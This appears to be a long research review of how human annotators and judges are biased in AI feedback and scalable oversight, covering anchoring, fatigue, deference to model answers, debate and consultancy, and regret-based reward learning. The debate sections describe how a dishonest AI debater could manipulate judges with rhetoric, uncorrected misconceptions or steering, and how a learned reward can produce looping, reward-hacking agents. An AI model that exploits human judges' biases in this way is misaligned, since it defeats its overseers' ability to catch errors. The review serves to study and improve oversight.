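Researchers can estimate how far advice shifts people's judgements when those judgements are numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI model's prediction on screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

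The researchers then fitted a regression to the 560 AI-assisted estimates:

final estimate = c + w₁ · (own earlier estimate) + w₂ · (AI's prediction)

Here c is a constant, w₁ is the weight on the person's own estimate and w₂ is the weight on the advice. The regression also allowed each person's answers to be generally higher or lower than other people's.

| Estimates included | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's prediction |
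| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

If a pathologist first estimates 30% and the AI predicts 60%, the regression predicts a final estimate of about 43% (0.55 × 30 + 0.44 × 60, leaving out the constant). The weights for untimed images give 42% and those for timed images give 44%, so time pressure makes little difference in this case.

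Giving advice a weight near one half is sensible if the advice and the person's own estimate are independent and about equally accurate. The pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points in the AI-assisted round without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 cases (7%), a pathologist who had been on the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold moved to the wrong side, in line with a wrong prediction. In 29 cases, a pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct one, in line with a correct prediction.

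The weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without AI. A pathologist who ignored the prediction would still give a somewhat different estimate on a second look. Her new estimate and the AI's prediction would both tend to follow the true percentage, so the regression would attribute some of the change to the AI. If her errors and the AI's were independent and about the same size, her first estimate and the prediction could have roughly equal weights even if she ignored the prediction. But people tend to repeat their own mistakes, which would raise the weight on their first estimate, so some of the 0.44 is likely to be real influence.

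The same problem affects the comparison between timed and untimed images. The countdown made people's first estimates less accurate, which alone would shift weight from those estimates to the AI's prediction. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would show how much of each weight to subtract.

### Suggestions that take work to correct

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether early impressions of an AI system affect how people review its later suggestions. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures supposedly extracted by AI from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Each person reviewed ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone.

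People who had started with three wrong suggestions treated the other seven about the same as people who had started with three correct ones. This is good evidence that early errors don't leave a strong lasting impression over a short task, but each suggestion could still have anchored annotators' judgement of the table it came with. The experiment couldn't measure that because it had no group that saw no suggestions.

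The error rates are also hard to interpret because no group annotated without suggestions. Annotators caught 82% of the spelling mistakes but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The suggestions may have misled them, or they may have found the tables containing those errors just as hard to annotate without help.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to supply the correct figure. Those who had to supply the figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

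Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them. That tendency would introduce more errors if the AI were right 95% of the time.

### The previous item and the previous question

An annotator who has just read a terrible answer may find the next one better by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. For example, an annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) said they tended to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. An annotator may instead keep her score close to the last one she gave.

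In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for both effects in existing datasets. They predicted each annotation from the same person's previous one, controlling for a reference judgement of the current item, which either came from experts or was an average over many annotators. If only the current item matters, the previous annotation should have a weight of zero.

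In two tasks with yes-or-no style answers, annotators were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given. In one of these tasks, where people judged which of two events happened first, having just given an answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about 43% among the more accurate annotators. This could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end.

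The weight was positive in a dataset of about 90,000 judgements of machine translations. It was only 0.03 among good annotators, but 0.19 among those whose work the dataset's creators had rejected as poor. The bias mattered more than the 0.03 suggests because everyone saw a given batch in the same order. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 annotators reduced this gap only to 0.12.

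The order of questions about a single item can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Beck and colleagues in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
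| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Annotators labeled text as hate speech 7 percentage points more often when asked about hate speech first, before offensive language, than when asked about it second. The order made little difference to how often they labeled text as offensive, which they did most often when both questions were on the same screen. Hiring more annotators won't remove such an effect if they all see the same layout.

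These studies all used labels or scores rather than comparisons. The previous item may have less influence on someone comparing two AI answers, because they have a reference point on the screen, but this is a guess.

### Does a long project make annotators careless?

Unlike anchoring, fatigue can change an annotator's judgement even when nothing on the screen suggests an answer, but there is less evidence on it. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students as they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

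The researchers also measured how many identical labels in a row each student gave. The average run was about 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a shift to "autopilot", which is plausible, but run length also depends on the mix of tweets. With the final dataset's proportions of positive, negative and neutral tweets in random order, a perfectly careful annotator would average runs of about 1.6. If 60% of a batch were negative, 30% neutral and 10% positive, the average would be about 1.9.

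The fall in agreement may also reflect changes in when the students worked. When all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart it was 0.65. The software hid their labels from each other, but labelling 901 tweets within the same minute suggests that they sometimes worked side by side, and they may have talked. Later batches also coincided with assignment deadlines and the end of the semester, and the students spread their work over more days. The study can't separate fatigue from these changes in schedule, and three people are too few to show how common the pattern is.

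Larger datasets don't show a simple decline in annotation quality over a session. In the translation data, each batch had 100 sentence pairs, and the influence of the previous score on good annotators fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were learning to use the scale. Beck and colleagues had people check only ten tables, which they acknowledge may have been too few for fatigue to appear. None of these studies randomly assigned people to shorter or longer sessions, which would be the best way to measure the effect of session length.

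### Random error or a shortcut

A tired annotator may pay less attention to everything and make more random errors, which the formula represents as a lower β. Or she may save effort with a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer because it looks more thorough. Kern and colleagues note similar behavior in surveys, where some respondents give incorrect answers to reduce the burden of follow-up questions.

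A simple extension of the formula covers both cases. Let t be an item's position in the session, Δr how much better answer A is than answer B, and ΔL how much longer it is:

log-odds of choosing A = β(t) · Δr + s(t) · ΔL

If fatigue only adds random error, β(t) falls during the session and s(t) stays the same. If fatigue leads annotators to use length as a shortcut for judging quality, s(t) rises. The table below gives the probability of choosing the better answer in invented examples where the answers differ by 1 in quality and 1 in length.

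| Annotator | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh (β = 2, s = 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Tired, random error (β = 0.5, s = 0) | 62% | 62% |
| Tired, shortcut (β = 0.5, s = 1.5) | 88% | 27% |

With random error, the fitted difference between the answers is a quarter of its former size but has the right sign. With the shortcut, the fit ranks the worse answer first whenever it is the longer one. The two are hard to tell apart by overall accuracy, which is 62% with random error and about 58% with the shortcut if the worse answer is longer in half the pairs.

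Repeated items could even be misleading. The annotator who uses the shortcut would make the same choice twice about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the one who makes random errors, and an annotator who always picked the longer answer would do so every time.

To tell the cases apart, developers need pairs with a known better answer, including many where that answer is shorter, placed at random early and late in the session. They should compare each person's early and late judgements, because the most tired people may quit early and leave a more careful group. This also requires records of who made each judgement, when, and after how much work. The absolute value of β is hard to estimate, but its change over a session is easier because the same pairs have the same reward difference wherever they appear.

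### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the concern from tiredness to stress. They hypothesize that sustained distressing work could change which answers annotators prefer, for instance by making emotionally validating answers more attractive. They offer five predictions and a plan for auditing the hypothesis, but no measurements of the effect.

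If the reward function depends on the annotator's state, the collected labels reflect the average of the choice probabilities across states. Suppose choices follow a logistic model, and rested annotators assign a direct answer a reward 1 higher than a reassuring one, while strained annotators do the reverse. If strained annotators give 60% of the labels, the direct answer is chosen 45% of the time, and the reward model learns to favour reassurance slightly. More data from the same working conditions won't change that. If annotators' states instead shift their preferences independently around a stable one, the effect is closer to random error.

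The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderators, who look at violent or abusive material all day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge there is less evidence about people who compare AI answers. They suggest strain could carry over when workers rotate between the two jobs.

Their audit would measure features of published models' answers, such as how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings. This could show that a model has the predicted style, but not that fatigue caused it, because rested annotators might also like validation. A stronger test would compare the same annotators' choices before and after difficult work, using random assignment. Outsiders can't run even an observational version on most RLHF data, because the data rarely include workload, breaks or what the annotator saw earlier.

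### Remedies from survey design

The easiest way to reduce order effects is to give each annotator the items in a different random order. Mathur and colleagues recommend this because the influence of the previous item then varies from person to person and averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues also list random order as a way to detect people who settle for the first acceptable answer. But if everyone adopts the shortcut of judging by length late in the session, random order won't remove it and will only spread its effects across more items.

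Developers can ask annotators for an independent judgement and store it before showing a suggested label. This takes more time but preserves the answer that the suggestion might have changed. A quicker option is to leave suggestions off a random subset of items, which measures their influence without removing it from the rest. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing several alternatives or the model's confidence, but they didn't test either.

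Developers should also avoid making one answer more work than another. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group decide whether suggestions are wrong and another correct them. In preference data collection, requiring a written explanation only for strong preferences similarly gives annotators an incentive to report weak ones.

Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, offers more general advice in slides on collecting labels: recruit many different people, pay them adequately, write instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, test the instructions and interface beforehand, and document everything. These precautions are sensible, but the studies above don't show how much each would improve a reward model.

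People outside a company can't check for any of these problems unless the company documents how it collected its feedback. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) analyse RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate it properly from different perspectives. If developers published the question wording, item order, session lengths and any on-screen suggestions, other researchers could start to estimate how much these affected the labels.

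## Deference to the AI system being judged

An annotator may also follow a system's answer because she believes it knows more than she does, and this is often reasonable. Suppose she thinks answer A is 60% likely to be correct and answer B 40%, and a system she knows to be right 75% of the time gives B. The system is three times as likely to give B when B is correct as when A is correct, so by Bayes' rule the odds on B triple. The odds of A against B go from 60:40 to 60:120, and her belief in A should fall to one third.

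On the log-odds scale, this is a fixed shift of log 3 (about 1.10) towards whichever answer the system gives. The calculation assumes that the system is equally accurate whichever answer is correct and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers.

Suppose she investigates and finds a passage that is four times as likely to turn up if A is correct as if it is not. A Bayesian reviewer would raise her belief in A from one third to two thirds. A reviewer who defers either never looks for the passage or gives it no weight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) connects this behaviour to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

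Even a reviewer who updates perfectly can be a poor source of training labels. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time and she would be right 60% of the time on her own. If her own confidence never goes above 75% and she learns nothing beyond the system's answer, she will always choose that answer. Her labels will then be 75% accurate, but they will endorse every mistake the system makes. Working alone, she would have rejected 60% of those mistakes, provided her errors were independent of the system's. An algorithm that knew how much she trusted the system could divide out the system's influence and recover her original judgment if she reported a probability, but not if she only clicked on an answer.

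### Questioning a model that is right 75% of the time

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people can tell when a usually reliable model is wrong. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and chose each person's four so that its direct answer was right on exactly three.

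Participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as resetting the conversation and asking again in different words. Nobody could look anything up online. A random half of the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two answers, and a random half knew about a possible bonus. Everyone gave a probability for each answer before and after the conversation, and typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

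| | Model's direct answer right | Model's direct answer wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants after the conversation | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Copying the model's direct answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The first two figures for participants are calculated from the paper's totals. People scored 55% on their own, so the model helped them, but they would have done even better by copying its answers.

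Participants did not defer completely to the model. Their belief in its direct answer rose by 1.51 in log-odds when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who knew only the model's track record would have moved by 1.10 in both cases. Averaged over all the questions, participants moved by 1.33, only slightly more than the track record justifies. Their overall trust was therefore about right, and their main difficulty was telling which answers deserved it.

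Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the correct answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Questioning therefore exposed the model's error in about a fifth of the 192 cases in which its direct answer was wrong. The share may be lower for later systems, because looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

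### Twenty minutes of online research

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers based in the UK each worked through 48 questions from the same four fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

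Final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. The paper's averages imply that between their first and last estimates, people moved towards GPT-4's answer by about 1.25 in log-odds when it was wrong and by 1.7 to 2.0 when it was right. Someone who started at 50% and moved by 1.25 would finish 78% sure of a wrong answer. The track record alone would have justified 75% confidence, so on these questions people would have done slightly better without the research.

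One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose which of two sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed only in the verb, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. One of the suggested research questions was whether their shared opening correctly translated "At the funeral, I". Confirming this supports part of GPT-4's answer, but it gives no reason to favor either sentence, since both begin the same way. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

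Confirmation bias is not the only possible explanation. GPT-4 learned largely from text on the web, so the questions it gets wrong may be ones on which web pages are also misleading. In that case, even an unbiased person researching them would grow more confident in the wrong answer. Separating the two explanations would require people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten people did so, but the experimenters didn't assign them at random, and ten is too few to settle the matter.

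### An earlier success with a simpler explanation

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported more encouraging results in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. (Scalable oversight means supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.) People who could talk to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either people alone or the model alone, both on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

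Recchia and colleagues reanalysed about 400 of the MMLU conversations and another 400 from a replication. Longer conversations were associated with worse answers, the opposite of what we would expect if cross-examination helped. Participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In the replication the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

A much simpler strategy could explain the original success. The person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%, while the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The strategy scores 72% (30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%), which beats both the person and the model, even though the person never notices a mistake by the model.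 The advantage over the model disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

This removes much of the reason for optimism about the MMLU result, though it doesn't refute it. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis also found no such link on QuALITY, where people using the model had also outperformed the model alone, and the simple strategy doesn't obviously explain that.

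### What debate and consultancy require of a judge

Two of the main protocols for scalable oversight have AI systems make a case to a human judge. In consultancy, one system argues for an answer, and the judge can usually question the system. Experimenters normally assign the answer so that the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a system argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Training can then reward the systems for winning.

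A judge in consultancy has to find the flaw in a bad argument herself. In a debate, the opponent can point it out, so she only has to recognise that the objection is sound. The debate proposal relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But the judge still has to side with the truth more often than not once both sides have made their best case.

If a judge's errors are random, adding more judges can correct them. When each judge independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict on a question, the majority verdict of 101 judges is correct about 98% of the time. When a shared misconception lowers that chance to 40%, the majority verdict is wrong about 98% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) models the human judge as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, and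 notes that the theory of debate assumes a protocol stays safe under both random and systematic error.

A judge can pick the wrong answer even when both debaters argue as well as they can. Suppose the honest debater's best argument moves a judge by 1 in log-odds towards the true answer, while a common misconception moves her by 1.5 the other way. She then picks the true answer 38% of the time, and the other debater only has to leave the misconception uncorrected. Training that rewards wins would therefore reward defending the false answer.

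The problem may be worse in recursive debates, where the debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*). If the human judges only the subproblem that the debaters end up disputing, a dishonest debater can steer towards the rare one that people get wrong. Irving separates this from failures of training by imagining that people judge every branch, instead of only the path the debaters choose. If people's biases make even that procedure unsafe, training the debaters well can't make the protocol safe. His example is the plan for people to check AI-produced safety research using scalable oversight, since people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely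 to catch.

Some of these failures have already occurred when people played the debaters. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, malicious debaters in early OpenAI experiments could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to locate.

### How human judges do in practice

In the best-known positive result, from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about stories that only the AI debaters could read and quote. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither story nor debate. The task was easier than debate's task will often be, because the debaters only had to give judges evidence they lacked, not correct a belief they already held.

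Two later experiments used judges who did have beliefs about the topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known facts about topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

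| Experiment and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The consultancy results show that deferring to an adviser that is often wrong can make judges less accurate. In the Covid experiment, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial beliefs.

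The large gain from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below 50% and tossing coins would also have improved their score. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, and coin-tossers would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Another 232 people in the same study read a debate before taking part in group discussions. When they are included, correct judgements rise from 157 out of 324 (48%) before the debate to 190 (59%) afterwards. That gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

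Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a consultant who must defend an assigned answer can be artificially weak. A judge who always defers to such a consultant scores 50%. If the system chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using any protocol had beaten this baseline with a modern frontier model as the consultant. Neither experiment in the table is such a test, because both assigned the consultant's position.

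Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. Each of 369 people read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story, then chose a culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias: repeating an early claim as an anchor, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or writing at greater length. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges earned an extra $0.50 for a correct verdict, which gave them a small incentive to resist.

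This is decent evidence that style can sway human judges, but the effect would probably be a different size in real debates. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or the padding, which is the main thing a debate is supposed to allow. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge could fairly take into account.

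Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one, so the two stories in which that side spoke second may just have been harder. If speaking order did cause the gap, it would be a bigger problem than the rhetoric.

### Getting judges to check

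Showing people arguments for both answers is the best-supported remedy in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. In the first experiment, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, which is when accuracy matters most for oversight. On average, these participants moved towards the model's direct answer by 1.07 in log-odds, very close to the 1.10 justified by its track record, while the others moved by 1.60. However, the improvement on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly (73% against 69%). The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical in general, with no clear sign that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

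Hiding the system's answer briefly is not enough to prevent deference. Participants in both experiments gave a probability before they saw any of the model's output, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. A longer delay looks more promising. The ten people who researched the 48 questions without ever seeing GPT-4's answers averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. Seeing the answers may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own 75%.

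Independent judgements are also more useful to a developer. If reviewers are right 73% of the time, the system 75%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. The questions they disagree on will contain nearly three quarters of the system's mistakes, and the developer can send those questions to an expert. Real errors probably overlap more, and nobody in Recchia and colleagues' study was randomly assigned to work unaided, so this benefit is still a hypothesis. Hiding the system's answer also fails when judges can guess it, as when someone assessing whether a model is aligned already knows that it will probably claim to be.

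Financial incentives have not been shown to help, though the tests were weak. In the first experiment, knowing about a £6 bonus made no significant difference. But the bonus depended on whether an AI model that imitated the participant's questioning would improve by 10 percentage points on other questions, and nobody earned it. In the second, the last 39 participants received $15 for each correct answer. They too became more confident in wrong answers after their research, and those without the suggested research questions scored 74%, the same as earlier participants without them who were not paid for accuracy. The instructions changed at the same time, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the money.

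UK AISI's agenda covers the wider problem of how to combine human raters' judgements so that training still rewards good outputs. UK AISI assumes that the model knows more than the raters and that its outputs have a true quality the raters can't immediately see. Its proposals include weighting judgements by confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss, giving them more time and providing weaker AI assistants. UK AISI presents these as research questions and doesn't claim that any of them works.

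Carro and colleagues provide early answers to some of these questions. When small groups of judges voted after reading a debate, with more confident judges counting for more, the share of correct group verdicts rose from 46% to 65%. An unweighted vote reached 62.5%. Discussion did not improve accuracy in human groups, where judges were right 63% of the time before talking and 62% after. Confidence was informative in this experiment, since judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. It would be a worse guide after the kind of research in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, which made people more confident in both wrong and right answers.

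Telling judges what to look for might also help. In the detective study, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before reaching a verdict. They haven't tested these checklists, and the people who mentioned physical evidence may have just been better at the task.

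UK AISI also wants research on a harder case, in which a human auditor watches a stream of AI actions that are nearly all harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the auditor notices a warning sign that is 50 times as likely to accompany a dangerous action as a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, an action with that sign has only about a 5% chance of being dangerous. The auditor would be right to think the system has probably done nothing wrong, but should investigate anyway if the possible harm is serious.

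## What people compare when they choose between two behaviours

Even a careful, rested annotator who is independent of the system she judges can answer a different question from the one the algorithm assumes she is answering. This is most likely when she compares short clips of an agent partway through a longer task, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did.

The algorithm's designers usually assume that she compares partial return, the sum of the rewards for the steps in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. Either quantity can go into the Boltzmann-rational formula. When luck plays no part, regret is:

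regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Here V is the highest total reward still available from a given position. Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for each step and starts four steps from its destination. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it driving two steps away.

| Clip | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
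| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −6 | 4 |

If annotators compare partial return, they choose each clip half the time. If they compare regret instead, with β = 1, then 98% of the time they choose the van that is getting closer, which is surely nearer to what people do.

The two quantities also differ when luck matters. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but still has positive regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision on average. The regret model also relies on the unrealistic assumption that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. People who plan over too short a horizon will fail to recognise it.

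### Which quantity fits human choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people recruited online. Participants first learned to drive a van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and most moves cost a dollar or two. They then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret.

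Regret predicted people's choices slightly better than partial return did. On held-out data, the regret model typically gave the actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing (cross-entropy losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to choose the clip that left the van better placed, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

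Partial return has another problem, even if people do compare it. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the formula's predictions for clips of equal length, so an algorithm can't learn from those comparisons whether the van's reward for each step is -1 or 1. If it were 1, the best plan would be to drive around forever without delivering anything. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best behaviour.

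The problem showed up in the study's own data. A reward function fitted using partial return produced a van that did worse than one driving at random, until the researchers collected extra comparisons chosen to help. With those included, both the partial return model and the regret model learned near-optimal driving from the full dataset, and the regret model did so more often from small samples.

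### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people compare regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it learns an estimate of the advantage function rather than a reward function, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed. Advantage is regret with the sign reversed, so the best action in any position has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2.

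Treating advantages as rewards would be harmless if the estimate of them were perfect. The agent could earn at most zero in total, which it would get by going straight to the destination. It would even learn faster, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

Learned values contain errors, and comparing behaviours of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's value. Suppose the learned values are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the destination then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so the van earns 1 by driving away and back, and it can repeat this loop forever. If the values are too low instead, every loop loses reward, and the agent tries to end the task even when it should keep going.

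Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that simply took the highest-advantage action at each step, a choice that a constant error can't affect. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the best loop gained or lost reward correctly predicted which agent did better. When the training clips included zero-reward steps after the end of the task, the constant error shrank but didn't disappear.

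The mistake is therefore mild on average, which may explain why algorithms based on partial return have worked so well. But as the constant drifts, performance holds steady until some loop yields a net reward, and then the agent stops finishing its task.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret measures how far a behaviour falls short of the best a perfect agent could do, but an annotator may have a less capable agent in mind. Suppose a cliff road saves a car time worth 10 compared with a longer road, and falling off is worth −200. For a perfect driver, the cliff road is better by 10. If the annotator thinks the car has a 10% chance of falling, the cliff road is worse by 11 on average, and she should prefer the longer road.

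In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose a human model that keeps the Boltzmann-rational form but calculates each action's advantage on the assumption that the agent will go on to behave as the annotator expects, instead of perfectly. The ideal belief about the agent's behaviour is the one that produces the preferences that train the best agent. Nobody can calculate this belief in practice, and Dandekar and colleagues use it only as a reference point.

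They then bound the damage from a wrong belief. Let δ be the annotator's error in judging the long-run value of one action in one situation, and let γ be the weight on reward one step later relative to reward now. Then:

performance after training ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. An error large enough to reverse the annotator's choice makes the agent take the wrong action whenever it reaches that situation, and it loses at most δ each time. In the worst case this happens at every step, and the discounted losses add up to δ/(1 − γ). The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and an agent that learns a separate action for each situation, so it doesn't cover neural networks, where an error in one situation can spread to others.

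The bound grows in proportion to δ, but the loss is zero until the error reverses a choice. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to several errors by using the largest δ, which understates the possible loss when two errors affect the same choice. For example, an annotator who underrates the best action by 1.5 and overrates another by 1.5 will pick the second even if it is worth 2 less. The agent then loses 2 per visit, which is more than the largest δ of 1.5.

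A further experiment used simulations in a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated annotators assumed a particular rate of random moves when giving their preferences. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rate annotators assumed | Agent's actual rate: 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
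| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

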